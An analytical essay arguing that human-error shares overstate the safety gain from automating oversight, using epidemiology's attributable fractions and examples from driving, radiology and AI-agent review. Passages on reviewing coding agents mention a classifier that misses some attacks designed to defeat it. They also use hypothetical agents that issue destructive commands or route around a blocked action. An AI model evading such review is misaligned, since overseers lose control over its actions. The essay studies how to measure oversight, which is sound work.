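# Why attributing failures to human error overstates the safety gain from automating oversight

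## What it means to blame failures on human error and to automate oversight

Investigators blame human error for most accidents in transport, industry and medicine. The human-error share is the percentage of recorded failures that investigators attribute to a person's error. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, put it at 50 to 90 percent, depending on the industry. The 94 percent figure that circulates for American roads originated with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

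A common argument for automation starts from such a figure. X percent of failures are due to human error; machines do not make human errors; so putting a machine in the person's place removes X percent of the failures. As an equation:

predicted gain = human-error share

If driver error accounts for 94 of every 100 crashes, the equation predicts that 6 will remain once cars drive themselves. One reason to doubt this prediction is that it is based entirely on records of human failure, so it would be the same for a good machine and a bad one. The important quantity is the replacement gain, the proportional fall in total harm when an AI system takes over from a person, and the equation is a guess at it.

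The share also depends on what counts as an error. Xiao and colleagues define human error as an unintentional deviation from intended actions or decisions, and add that no universal definition exists. Drinking before driving fits that definition badly. But in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, a short guide to the sources of the 90 percent claim, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith says that the term should certainly cover drinking and texting.

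### The argument in debates about driving

Gary Shapiro, executive chair of the Consumer Technology Association, an American trade group, comes close to equating the share of crashes blamed on human error with the share that automation would prevent. In *Congress' belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries*, Shapiro (2026) asks readers to imagine a law that would "save more than 30,000 American lives" a year, then states that "human error causes over 90% of collisions". He does not show where the 30,000 comes from. But *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant 2026) reports that NHTSA's early estimate of road deaths for 2025 was 36,640, and 90 percent of that is about 33,000. Shapiro's number is therefore roughly what would result if self-driving cars replaced every driver and every death ascribed to error disappeared. Elsewhere in the column he claims only that the cars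 will "dramatically reduce these crashes", which is much easier to defend.

On 17 June 2026 the British government published a loose account and a more careful one of how self-driving vehicles would affect human error. The press release announcing a consultation on safety rules, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), said that "technology could cut out human error altogether" and that drivers contributed to 88 percent of reported collisions. The quoted claim is hard to dispute literally, because a car without a driver has no driver's errors, but a hurried reader may expect 88 percent fewer collisions. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), described the 88 percent as collisions in which human error was "a contributory factor". It added that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, especially in traffic shared with human drivers,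 and that it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions. A year earlier the Department for Transport had cited the same 88 percent and said that self-driving vehicles were "aiming to reduce human error".

At a February 2026 hearing, U.S. Senator Ted Cruz attributed the "vast majority" of crashes to human error and pointed out that autonomous systems do not drive drunk or text at the wheel (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz*). He also cited crash data from autonomous vehicles, which is a separate and better argument. Fulton (2026) was more careful than most, telling a House committee that human error is the "final critical factor" in over 90 percent of cases but that this does not make it the only reason. A UK parliamentary committee warned that optimistic predictions often rest on "assertions about human error that ignore other risks".

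### What the equation assumes

The equation holds if each failure has one cause, the replacement makes no errors of its own, and everything else stays the same.

Smith writes that some ninety percent of crashes are caused "at least in part" by human error, so those crashes may have other causes too. Suppose a driver glances at a phone on a wet road, the car ahead brakes, and the two collide. An investigator can fairly record driver error, but an attentive driver, human or machine, might have skidded into the same car. The record doesn't show whether removing the error would have prevented the crash.

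Where the driver's error did matter, replacing the driver may not be the only remedy. Cantwell (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, told the same Senate hearing that automatic emergency braking has cut injuries from rear collisions by 60 percent. Those cars still have human drivers who can still be distracted, so part of the safety gain that the equation credits to removing the driver is available while keeping the driver.

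The phrase "machines do not make human errors" is true, but the argument that relies on it needs machines to make no errors at all. Smith observes that automation "shifts some error from driver to designer". Much of what investigators classify as human error is also not peculiar to humans. Only people drive drunk or text, but software can also misjudge a gap or fail to see a cyclist against low sun, though perhaps in different conditions. According to NHTSA figures that Defant reports, distracted driving killed 3,208 people in 2024, about 8 percent of the 39,254 road deaths. Drunk driving adds to the share of deaths caused by failings that a machine plainly cannot have, but that share should not be confused with the whole share attributed to human error.

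The condition that "everything else stays the same" involves many assumptions. People who no longer have to drive may travel more. Other road users may also adjust. One respondent to an earlier British call for evidence suggested that human drivers might become more aggressive around automated cars that seemed too cautious. Accident records, by design, list the occasions when a person failed and omit those when a person noticed something odd and prevented a crash. Smith notes that "humans can be amazing drivers", and a replacement has to match those unrecorded successes before it improves safety.

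The safety gain can still be large. In *Automated vehicles*, the British government cites peer-reviewed research by the American robotaxi company Waymo that found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. That reduction is close to the share of crashes usually attributed to human error. But it was calculated by comparing crash records, so it would be the same if investigators blamed drivers for only half of all crashes.

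### Operators, reviewers and assistants

Oversight means checking or controlling an activity to stop harmful actions or outputs, whether a person or a machine does the overseeing. It covers jobs that fail in different ways, so it matters which one is automated.

An operator carries out the activity. A driver, for example, steers the car, and a driver's mistake can create a danger. Replacing the operator therefore changes both how often dangers arise and how often they are averted.

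A reviewer judges something they did not create and decides whether it can go ahead or needs attention. A radiologist reading a mammogram may overlook a tumour but did not cause it. Similarly, a programmer who approves the commands of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) did not write the command that deletes the database. Replacing the reviewer changes only the check and leaves the source of danger in place.

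Both kinds of review are now candidates for replacement. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, is prepared to start replacing radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allows it. His argument is largely about cost. Review of AI agents' actions has already been partly automated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that, for most individual and team subscribers, an automated classifier will by default decide on each action in the company's coding tool instead of the user. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

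The alternative is to assist the operator, as emergency braking does. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) contrasts Katz's plan with recent years, when the number of American radiologists grew because working with AI made them more effective. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call for similar help for people who supervise AI agents. Their proposals include having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, grouping related actions for a single review, rotating staff, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

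Arguments for replacing human reviewers usually start from human weakness and seldom quote a figure like 94 percent. For example, John Tredennick, the chief executive of a legal-search company, says in EDRM's *Five Reasons Why Your Best Document Reviewer Isn't Human Anymore* (2026) that AI reviewers "never get tired, distracted, or just have an off day". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes an interview in which Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that "humans are not terribly consistent". SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) argues instead that AI systems make far too many decisions for people to check one at a time. This argument from speed does not depend on the equation. The argument from human weakness has the same gap as the equation, because it draws a conclusion about a machine from a list of human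 failings when the machine may have different ones.

Human reviewers do have these failings. Brandwine, quoted more fully in Hembree's (2026) *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. Hembree also notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in removing the human checkpoint, since it sells the agents that the checkpoint slows down. But Mitchell and colleagues, who want to keep people in charge, give much the same diagnosis. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve, and they add that long use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs. The two camps agree that reviewers tire but draw opposite conclusions. Tiredness alone cannot settle the disagreement, but measuring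 how each kind of reviewer performs on the same cases could. Anthropic ran such a test before it changed the default.

### Counting what a reviewer lets through

A small invented example illustrates the few terms needed to measure a reviewer. In it, a reviewer sees 1,000 cases in a month, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
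| Harmless cases | 30 | 960 | 990 |

The 2 harmful cases that the reviewer lets through are misses. The miss rate is misses divided by harmful cases reviewed, here 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. The 30 harmless cases that the reviewer stops are false alarms, about 3 percent of all harmless cases. The hazard flow is the number of harmful cases that reach the reviewer in a given period, here 10 a month.

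Accuracy and approval rate, two other summaries of the same table, are misleading. The reviewer is wrong 32 times, for an accuracy of 96.8 percent. Someone who approved everything unread would be wrong only 10 times, for an accuracy of 99 percent, but would have a miss rate of 100 percent. The reviewer approves 96 percent of cases, and a perfect one would approve 99 percent. Anthropic's observation that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts is therefore compatible with either careless or fairly good review. The company itself grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

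A miss rate also depends on which harmful cases are tested. Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 7 percent of synthetic attacks built to defeat it, and cautions against treating that figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

False alarms waste time and can also raise the miss rate. In the table, 30 of the 38 stopped cases are harmless, so roughly four alarms in five are false. Hembree quotes Brandwine's example of the emergency room, where monitors beep so often for no reason that staff stop responding. Anyone who has to act on the reviewer's alarms is in a similar position.

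In the example, if nothing after the review can prevent the harm, an investigator who looks into the 2 harmful cases that got through will find that a person approved each of them. The human-error share is then 100 percent, so by the equation, an AI reviewer would remove all the harm. But the share would also be 100 percent if the person had missed 1 harmful case, or 9, so the share attributed to whoever makes the last check gives no information about their miss rate. An AI reviewer would cut the harm by half if it missed 1 of the 10 harmful cases, but raise it by half if it missed 3.

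Even that comparison assumes a steady hazard flow. With no later safeguard, the number of harmful cases that get through is

hazard flow × miss rate

and automation can change both. Anthropic reports that among business customers, users of its automated reviewer complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for merging. If dangerous commands rose in the same proportion, a hazard flow of 10 a month would become 12.5. An AI reviewer with a miss rate of 10 percent would then let through 1.25 harmful cases a month on average instead of 1, and the replacement gain would be 37.5 percent, not 50. Whether they do rise like that is an open question, since Anthropic counted finished work there and not dangerous commands.

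The hazard flow can also fall without any change of reviewer. When agents issue fewer dangerous commands, reviewers, whether human or AI, have fewer to miss. Amazon's response to tired reviewers, as Hembree describes it, relies heavily on narrow permissions for each agent, along with automated guardrails and complete logs. Brandwine also found that telling an agent why an action would cause an outage, instead of only forbidding it, steered the agent towards safer routes.

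## Attributable fractions and why they add up to more than 100 percent

The human-error share is an attempt to measure how much of an outcome is due to one cause. Epidemiologists have tried to do the same for diseases since the early 1950s, using measures they call attributable fractions. The basic calculation subtracts the number of cases that would have occurred without the cause from the number that did occur, then divides the result by the number that did occur. *Population attributable fraction*, an article in the *BMJ*, illustrates this with Richard Doll's early figures for smoking. Doll put lung cancer deaths in England and Wales at 11,189 and estimated that there would have been 1,875 if nobody had smoked, so the fraction was 83 percent.

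The attributable fraction depends on the 1,875, which nobody can observe. Epidemiologists estimate such numbers by comparing people who have the suspected cause with similar people who lack it. Accident investigators usually cannot make this comparison, because they look only at the occasions that ended in an accident.

### Levin's formula

In 1953 the epidemiologist Morton Levin published a formula that needs only two quantities:

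attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of the population with the exposure (the suspected cause, such as smoking). RR is the relative risk, which is the risk of disease with the exposure divided by the risk without it.

Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, gives an example in which half the population has the exposure and the relative risk is 9. Then p(RR − 1) is 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the attributable fraction is 4/(1 + 4), or 80 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 1,000 exposed people have a 9 percent risk and 1,000 unexposed people have a 1 percent risk, there will be 90 + 10 = 100 cases. Without the exposure, all 2,000 people would have a 1 percent risk, and there would be 20 cases, 80 fewer. If only 5 percent of people had the exposure, the same relative risk would give a fraction of 29 percent. A very dangerous exposure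 can therefore account for little disease if it is rare.

Levin's formula is correct only if exposed people would have had the same risk as unexposed people if they had not been exposed. Suzuki and Yamamoto (2023), in *Attributable fraction and related measures*, give an example where this assumption fails. Being overweight raises the risk of death by a fifth among both smokers and non-smokers. But most of the smokers are of normal weight, so only 72 of 500 overweight people die, compared with 90 of 500 people of normal weight. If nobody had been overweight, 150 people would have died instead of 162, so the true attributable fraction is 7.4 percent. Levin's formula gives minus 11 percent with the raw relative risk of 0.8 and 9 percent with the corrected relative risk of 1.2. Suzuki and Yamamoto think that using a corrected relative risk in the formula may be the most common error in applying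 it.

Olli Miettinen's formula of 1974 avoids that problem, and it is also easier to compare with accident statistics:

attributable fraction = share of cases with the exposure × (RR − 1) / RR

If investigators find a lapse of attention in 90 percent of crashes, the attributable fraction still depends on how much a lapse raises the risk of a crash. If a lapse makes a crash three times as likely, the fraction is 90 × 2/3 = 60 percent. If it makes a crash ten times as likely, the fraction is 81 percent. If lapses are just as common on trips that end safely, the relative risk is 1 and the fraction is zero. Counting errors in accident files gives the 90 percent but not the relative risk.

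Good investigators note that an error was present and also judge whether it contributed. To judge that, they need some idea of how several causes can produce one accident.

### Component causes and double counting

Epidemiologists often use a model of causation that Kenneth Rothman introduced to their field. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease. Each condition is a component cause. "Minimal" means that every component is needed, so blocking any one of them stops that set from producing the disease.

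In their example, someone with poor balance from an old head injury wears unsuitable shoes on an icy path with no handrail, falls, and breaks a hip. A handrail, better shoes or a thaw might each have prevented the fracture. None of these causes makes the others less important.

Rothman and Greenland also discuss why people tend to single out one component as "the" cause. We say that flipping a switch makes the light come on, although the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. We credit the switch because it is usually the last thing to change. A driver's or reviewer's action is often like the switch, because it comes last, long after the road, the vehicle and the rules were in place.

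Rothman and Greenland use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years, to show how this affects percentages. They assume that all differences between the rates are causal.

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink have a rate of 12. If they did not smoke, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they did not drink, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67 percent. The two percentages add up to 142, but removing both exposures would lower the rate to 1, which prevents 11 of every 12 cases, or 92 percent.

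If we assume that no case has two complete sets of causes at once, we can find the source of the surplus by subtraction. Of the 12 cases, 1 would occur anyway. Smoking alone adds 3, since the rate among smokers who don't drink is 4, and alcohol alone adds 2. The remaining 6 cases need both. They are counted twice, once in the 9 cases attributed to smoking and once in the 8 attributed to alcohol, so the number of cases due to smoking, alcohol or both is 9 + 8 − 6 = 11.

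Both percentages are correct, but it is a mistake to treat them as parts of one total. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s in which scientists at the American National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40 percent of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and concluded that much less than 40 percent was left over. Their reasoning fails because the same cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos. For the same reason, if human error accounts for 94 percent of crashes, better roads and vehicles might still prevent more than 6 percent.

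A table of attributable fractions can hide their overlap even when the people who made it know about it. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published influential estimates of the causes of American cancer deaths. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, reports that their best estimates totaled 97 percent. Doll and Peto knew that such shares overlap, and wrote that they hoped nobody would add them together. When Peto published a nearly identical table in 1985, he added a row giving the total as "200 or more".

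Krieger also says that the fractions for several causes must total more than 100 percent, which is too strong. As Benichou explains, the separate fractions add up to the fraction for removing all the exposures if nobody has more than one exposure, or if the exposures' risks are additive. In the cancer example, additive risks would give smokers who drink a rate of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. Smoking would then account for 50 percent of their cases, alcohol for 33 percent, and both together for 83 percent. The surplus appears when causes do harm only in combination, as when a driver glances at a phone while the car ahead is braking.

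An attributable fraction also depends on how broadly one defines the cause. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that one could report a fraction of 100 percent for breast cancer by naming "age over 15" as the risk factor. Rothman and Greenland make the same point about a well-known claim from 1960 that as much as 90 percent of cancer is environmental. If "environment" covers everything that isn't genetic, the right figure is 100 percent for any disease. "Human error" is a similarly broad category. The more behaviour it covers, from drunkenness to braking slightly late, the closer its share gets to 100 percent and the less anyone learns about what to change.

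### Dividing up the overlap

Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed a way round the surplus in 1995. Their sequential attributable fractions remove the causes one after another and credit each with only the further reduction that it brings. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, show that the steps always add up to the fraction for removing all the causes together, whatever the order. The size of each step, however, does depend on the order. For the people who smoke and drink:

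| | Credit to smoking | Credit to alcohol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove smoking, then alcohol (12 → 3 → 1) | 75% | 17% | 92% |
| Remove alcohol, then smoking (12 → 4 → 1) | 25% | 67% | 92% |
| Average of the two orders | 50% | 42% | 92% |

Eide and Gefeller called the figures in the bottom row average attributable fractions. Averaging makes the shares sum to 92 percent, the fraction attributable to the two exposures together, and the shares do not depend on which exposure is removed first. But they do not give the effect of any intervention. Smoking's average share is 50 percent, but a campaign that ended smoking in this group would prevent 75 percent of cases if people went on drinking and 25 percent if they had already stopped drinking.

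Real data show the same pattern. Benichou uses a French study of oesophageal cancer, with 200 patients and 775 people for comparison, to estimate the effect of removing heavier drinking (40 grams of alcohol a day or more) and heavier smoking (10 grams of tobacco a day or more). Removing the drinking first prevents 70.9 percent of cases, and then removing the smoking prevents another 15.3 percent. In the opposite order, removing the smoking prevents 32.4 percent and removing the drinking prevents another 53.8 percent. The averages across the two orders are 62.4 percent for drinking and 23.9 percent for smoking. These averages rank the two exposures sensibly, since drinking accounts for more cases in both orders. But a health department deciding whether to add an anti-smoking programme to a successful alcohol programme needs the 15.3 percent figure rather than the average for smoking.

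Another approach is to leave the overlap undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights that count cases needing several exposures together as a separate class, so the total is exactly 100 percent. The subtraction above is a simple version: 8 percent of the cancers would occur anyway, 25 percent need smoking but not alcohol, 17 percent need alcohol but not smoking, and 50 percent need both. This breakdown is more informative than the averages, but it depends on hard-to-check assumptions about how the causes combine.

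All of this arithmetic depends on the assumption that removing one cause doesn't change the others. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of a better diet, which prevents some strokes and also lowers blood pressure. A later programme against high blood pressure then prevents fewer strokes, both because there are fewer left to prevent and because blood pressure is already lower. Something similar could happen with software agents. Narrower permissions would leave a reviewer fewer dangerous commands to catch, and might also make the reviewer less tired by reducing the number of approval requests.

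### Excess and etiologic fractions

So far, "due to" has meant that the case would not have happened without the cause. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) separates this meaning from a looser one. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have happened in the period without the cause. The etiologic fraction is the share of cases in which the cause played any part, including those that would have happened later anyway.

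In a hypothetical example, a group of former military personnel were exposed to radiation during a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so even without the radiation. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25 percent.

The etiologic fraction depends on biology that can't be inferred from the counts. If the radiation caused mutations in six people and had no effect on anyone else, it played a part in six cases, and the etiologic fraction is also 25 percent. But suppose it made every leukaemia arrive five years early. Without the radiation, the six cases from the last five years of the period would have occurred after the period ended, and the other 18 would have occurred later within it. The radiation then harmed all 24 people, and the etiologic fraction is 100 percent. A larger study would not help to decide between these possibilities,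 because both produce the same counts.

Greenland and Robins also describe a soldier killed by a machine-gun bullet ten seconds before a shell explodes in the same trench. The bullet caused the death, whether or not the shell would have killed the soldier.

Investigators who record that errors contributed to accidents are measuring something like the etiologic fraction. In the wet-road collision described earlier, the driver's glance at a phone may have played a part even if an attentive driver would have skidded into the same car a moment later. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) distinguishes "why does it happen?" from "what if?". Investigators mostly ask the first question, but anyone forecasting what automation would prevent is asking the second, and Greenland and Robins recommend the excess fraction for questions of planning and policy.

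Epidemiologists are more used to the opposite confusion. According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, researchers often hope to read their result as an etiologic fraction when they have probably calculated an excess fraction, which is only a lower bound for it. People who argue from the human-error share start near the etiologic fraction and read it as the excess fraction. If errors never prevent accidents, the excess fraction cannot be the larger of the two. So even if investigators found every contributing error and judged each one correctly, the human-error share would be a ceiling on what removing the errors could prevent. It might be close to the true figure or far above it. (The vocabulary doesn't help. Ferguson and colleagues note that many epidemiologists use "etiologic fraction" for the preventable share, which is nearly the reverse of Greenland and Robins's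 usage.)

The gap between the two fractions is widest when a second set of causes would have produced the same failure without the first. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) calls such causes redundant and argues that they are always present to some extent. Suppose an AI agent issues the same destructive command twice and a reviewer approves it both times. Refusing only one request would not have saved the database, so the excess fraction for each approval is zero. Refusing both would have saved it, so the separate fractions add up to less than the fraction for removing both causes. Adding separate fractions can therefore understate the effect of removing several causes together, as well as overstate it.

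The length of the period over which harm is counted also matters. If a reviewer blocks a dangerous command and the agent reaches the same result another way an hour later, the block prevented a loss that hour but not that day. Counting each approval separately would overstate how much harm better review prevents.

The excess fraction alone is not enough for a forecast. Benichou lists three conditions for reading an attributable fraction as the share of cases that prevention could eliminate: the estimate is unbiased, the exposure is a cause, and removing it leaves the other risk factors unchanged. Levine adds that there must be an actual intervention that removes the risk and changes nothing else, which is hard to achieve when the intervention is a new driver or a new reviewer.

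### An agent, a reviewer and a backup

Component causes fit oversight well, because harm usually requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose an AI agent issues 100 commands a month that would destroy data. A human reviewer stops 80 and misses 20. The company keeps backups, which are a later safeguard (something after the review that can still prevent the harm), and they fail for a quarter of the missed commands. The company therefore loses data 5 times a month:

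100 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 5

Each of the 5 losses happened only because the agent made a mistake, the reviewer missed it and the backup failed. Without the agent's mistakes there would have been no losses, so the excess fraction for the agent is 100 percent. For the same reason, it is also 100 percent for the reviewer and for the backups. Vendors of a safer agent, an automated reviewer and a better backup system could each truthfully tell the company that their product addresses a cause of every loss.

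Sequential fractions give the whole 100 percent to whichever component the company fixes first and nothing to the other two. Each component averages 33 percent across all six possible orders. That division is fair, but it doesn't help the company decide where to spend its money.

No company will remove every mistake or every miss, so it is more useful to ask what a partial improvement would do. Benichou describes a measure for this, the generalized impact fraction, which is the proportional fall in cases when an exposure drops to a lower level instead of to zero. Halving the agent's dangerous commands would cut the losses from 5 to 2.5 a month, as would halving the reviewer's miss rate or the failure rate of the backups. Doing all three would leave 0.625 losses a month, a fall of 87.5 percent. This calculation is correct only if the commands the reviewer misses are no harder for the backups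 to undo than the rest, which may not be true. The choice of which rate to reduce should therefore depend on which is cheapest to halve, and the 100 percent figures can't be used to determine that.

### How the fraction depends on other causes

In the example so far, the reviewer's share is 100 percent because every loss comes from an action the reviewer approved. Now suppose the agent is also allowed to send emails without approval, and 5 of these emails leak confidential data each month. Backups can't undo a leak, so the company has 10 harmful incidents a month. The reviewer's misses account for 5 of them, or 50 percent.

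The company then buys better backups, which fail one time in twenty instead of one in four. The reviewer still misses 20 commands, but only 1 of them leads to a loss. Adding the 5 leaks makes 6 incidents, so the reviewer's share falls to 17 percent. If the company had cancelled its backups instead, all 20 misses would have led to losses, and the reviewer's share would have risen to 20 out of 25, or 80 percent, even though the reviewer's miss rate is 20 percent in every case.

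Epidemiologists use the term "cofactors" for the other conditions that a cause needs or that weaken it. Greenland and Robins illustrate their influence with phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that can lead to severe intellectual disability, but only if the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population where everyone eats very little phenylalanine, the share of such disability due to the gene is close to zero, although the gene is the same. Rothman and Greenland give a similar example of a strain of chickens whose legs turn yellow if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will conclude that the colour is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds white corn will blame the diet.

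*Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) shows that the overall fraction is an average of the fractions in each group, weighted by each group's share of the cases rather than its share of the population. In the paper's hypothetical trial of a preventive treatment, the group at highest risk is half of the participants but has 66 percent of the cases, so it gets 66 percent of the weight. An overall fraction for reviewers' errors would likewise give the most weight to the kind of work that produces the most incidents. It could therefore change a good deal if a company moved its agents from test systems to live ones, even if its reviewers performed exactly as before.

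A share from one company's incident log, or one country's accident records, is therefore a poor guide to another's. Benichou says that relative risks usually carry over better between populations because they do not depend on how common the exposure is. A reviewer's miss rate has a similar advantage, since it can change when the harmful cases become harder to spot but does not change because of better backups alone.

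## Replacing a reviewer is not the same as removing the reviewer's errors

To reduce human error in its reviews, a company has to make a specific change, such as training the reviewers, giving them more time, adding a second reader or installing an AI reviewer. Each of these has effects beyond the errors it prevents. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, similarly criticised health researchers for estimating how much longer people would live if a cause of death such as lung cancer disappeared, without naming anything that would make it disappear.

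### Naming the action

Greenland's example is a lifelong heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If he had never started smoking, he might have lived much longer, because his risk of heart disease and many other illnesses would also have been lower. If chemotherapy had cured the tumour, he might have died of a heart attack soon afterwards, because smoking had already narrowed his arteries. There is therefore no single answer to how long he would have lived without the lung cancer.

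Greenland concluded that projections of this kind give a "grossly overoptimistic picture" of what policy can achieve. A real programme rarely has the same effect as making its target vanish, except perhaps in simple cases such as the eradication of smallpox. The projections can also draw money towards common and costly problems that have no good remedy, and away from smaller problems that have one.

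Human error is an outcome in the same sense, because no manager can set it to zero directly. Suppose a reviewer of an AI agent's commands lets four harmful ones through. The first used an option the reviewer had never seen, the second arrived at the end of a long shift, the third had a mistake in the middle of a long file path, and the fourth looked harmless because the approval screen did not show the file that made it dangerous. An investigator could record all four as human error. Training would probably catch the unfamiliar option, and slower work might catch the wrong path. A fresh second reader might catch the command that came late in the shift, but not the hidden danger if both readers saw the same screen. An AI reviewer that opened every file might catch the hidden danger too, but then approve a command that the human would have refused, knowing that auditors needed the affected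 database the next day.

Greenland adds that even a treatment that prevents exactly the right outcome, with no side effects, can extend lives by less than expected. Statisticians usually predict how long the patients it saves will live by looking at similar people who never had the disease. But heavy smokers who never get lung cancer may have better DNA repair, which would protect them from other cancers as well. The prediction then overestimates how long patients will live if they avoided lung cancer only because of the treatment. A company makes the same mistake if it tests an AI reviewer on harmful commands that its staff caught and expects similar results on the ones they missed, which are probably harder to recognise.

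### Whether human error has an effect of its own

Hernán and Taubman (2008) argued in *Does obesity shorten life?* that a proper causal question about obesity and mortality must specify how people's weight would change, which studies of the subject fail to do. Different ways of reaching the same body mass index may lead to different death rates.

*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates the point with a man called Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, a heart attack kills him at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is therefore too vague, because the effect depends on how he gains them.

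Hernán and Robins ask only for enough detail to remove meaningful vagueness. Researchers studying running need not specify whether people go round the park clockwise. For an AI reviewer, the details that matter probably include how suspicious a command must look before the system blocks it, and who deals with blocked commands. The textbook also describes two hypothetical trials that test the same operation under identical protocols. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, doctors refer patients to surgeons without regard to risk, and many more die. Two companies could likewise install the same AI reviewer and get different results if only one sends its hardest cases to a specialist.

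The computer scientist Judea Pearl rejects the requirement. In his reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he argues that a cause can have a definite effect even if every available way of changing it has side effects. Nobody can change the air pressure in a tyre without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, yet the pressure still affects how bumpy the ride is. Pearl defines the effect of obesity as the result of a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity to a given level and leaves everything else as it was.

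Pearl also gives a practical reason for wanting such a quantity. No law can stop people smoking, though a government can ban cigarette advertising. Researchers still estimate the effect of smoking itself, because that effect is stable across countries and helps them assess many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, neither a cigarette tax nor a school campaign would reduce it. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, make a similar objection to tying causes to feasible interventions. Scientists held that high cholesterol caused heart disease long before statins gave doctors an effective way to lower it.

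On Pearl's view, "the effect of reviewers' errors" makes sense, and the excess fraction measures it. This figure is useful because if it were close to zero, no remedy that works by preventing those errors could help much. But Pearl agrees that practical interventions have side effects, which anyone evaluating a policy has to include in the model. The two sides disagree about whether obesity has an effect of its own, but they largely agree about what a forecast needs. The human-error share combines a great many different changes. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* sensibly suggests that researchers should state which changes their estimate combines, since arguably no exposure is ever perfectly well defined.

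### Removed, shared and new misses

The simplest way for a company to test replacing a human reviewer with a particular AI reviewer is to give both the same cases. A harmful case that both let through is a shared miss. One that only the human lets through is a removed miss, and one that only the AI lets through is a new miss.

The human's total is the shared misses plus the removed ones, and the AI's total is the shared misses plus the new ones. The shared misses cancel when we subtract one total from the other. If every miss does equal harm, and there is no other source of harm, then

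replacement gain = (removed misses − new misses) / all human misses

Suppose a human reviewer lets through 20 of 100 harmful commands. An AI reviewer stops 15 of those 20 but lets through 7 that the human would have stopped. Replacing the human with the AI reduces the number of harmful commands let through from 20 to 12, or by 40 percent. A vendor who tested the AI only on the 20 commands in the company's incident log would report a 75 percent reduction, because the log omits the commands the human stopped, including the 7 that the AI lets through.

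The two miss rates alone give the same 40 percent reduction, since the human misses 20 commands and the AI misses 12 (1 − 12/20 = 0.4). Counting removed and new misses separately is still worthwhile because the new misses may be more serious than the ones they replace. The separate counts also show what would happen if the company kept both reviewers and let either of them block a command. Only the 5 shared misses would then get through, 75 percent fewer than with the human alone, though the staff would also have to deal with both reviewers' false alarms. Only measurement can show how much the misses of real reviewers overlap.

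### From a fixed set of cases to deployment

Outside a test, the number of harmful cases can change, and other safeguards may catch some of the misses. The total is

harm = hazard flow × miss rate × probability that later safeguards fail + harm that never passes through review + harm that the reviewer causes

The last term covers damage the review itself causes, such as when an AI reviewer blocks an urgent security fix or leaks the confidential code it reads. The replacement gain is 1 minus the ratio of the harm with the AI reviewer to the harm with the human one.

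In the earlier example of the company with unreliable backups, the human reviewer missed 20 of the 100 dangerous commands each month, and backups failed in 25 percent of those cases, causing 5 data losses. Unreviewed emails caused 5 leaks. An AI reviewer that missed 12 percent of the dangerous commands would cut the data losses to 3, but the number of leaks would not change. Total harm would fall from 10 incidents to 8, a gain of 20 percent, although the same AI reviewer scored 40 percent on the fixed set of cases.

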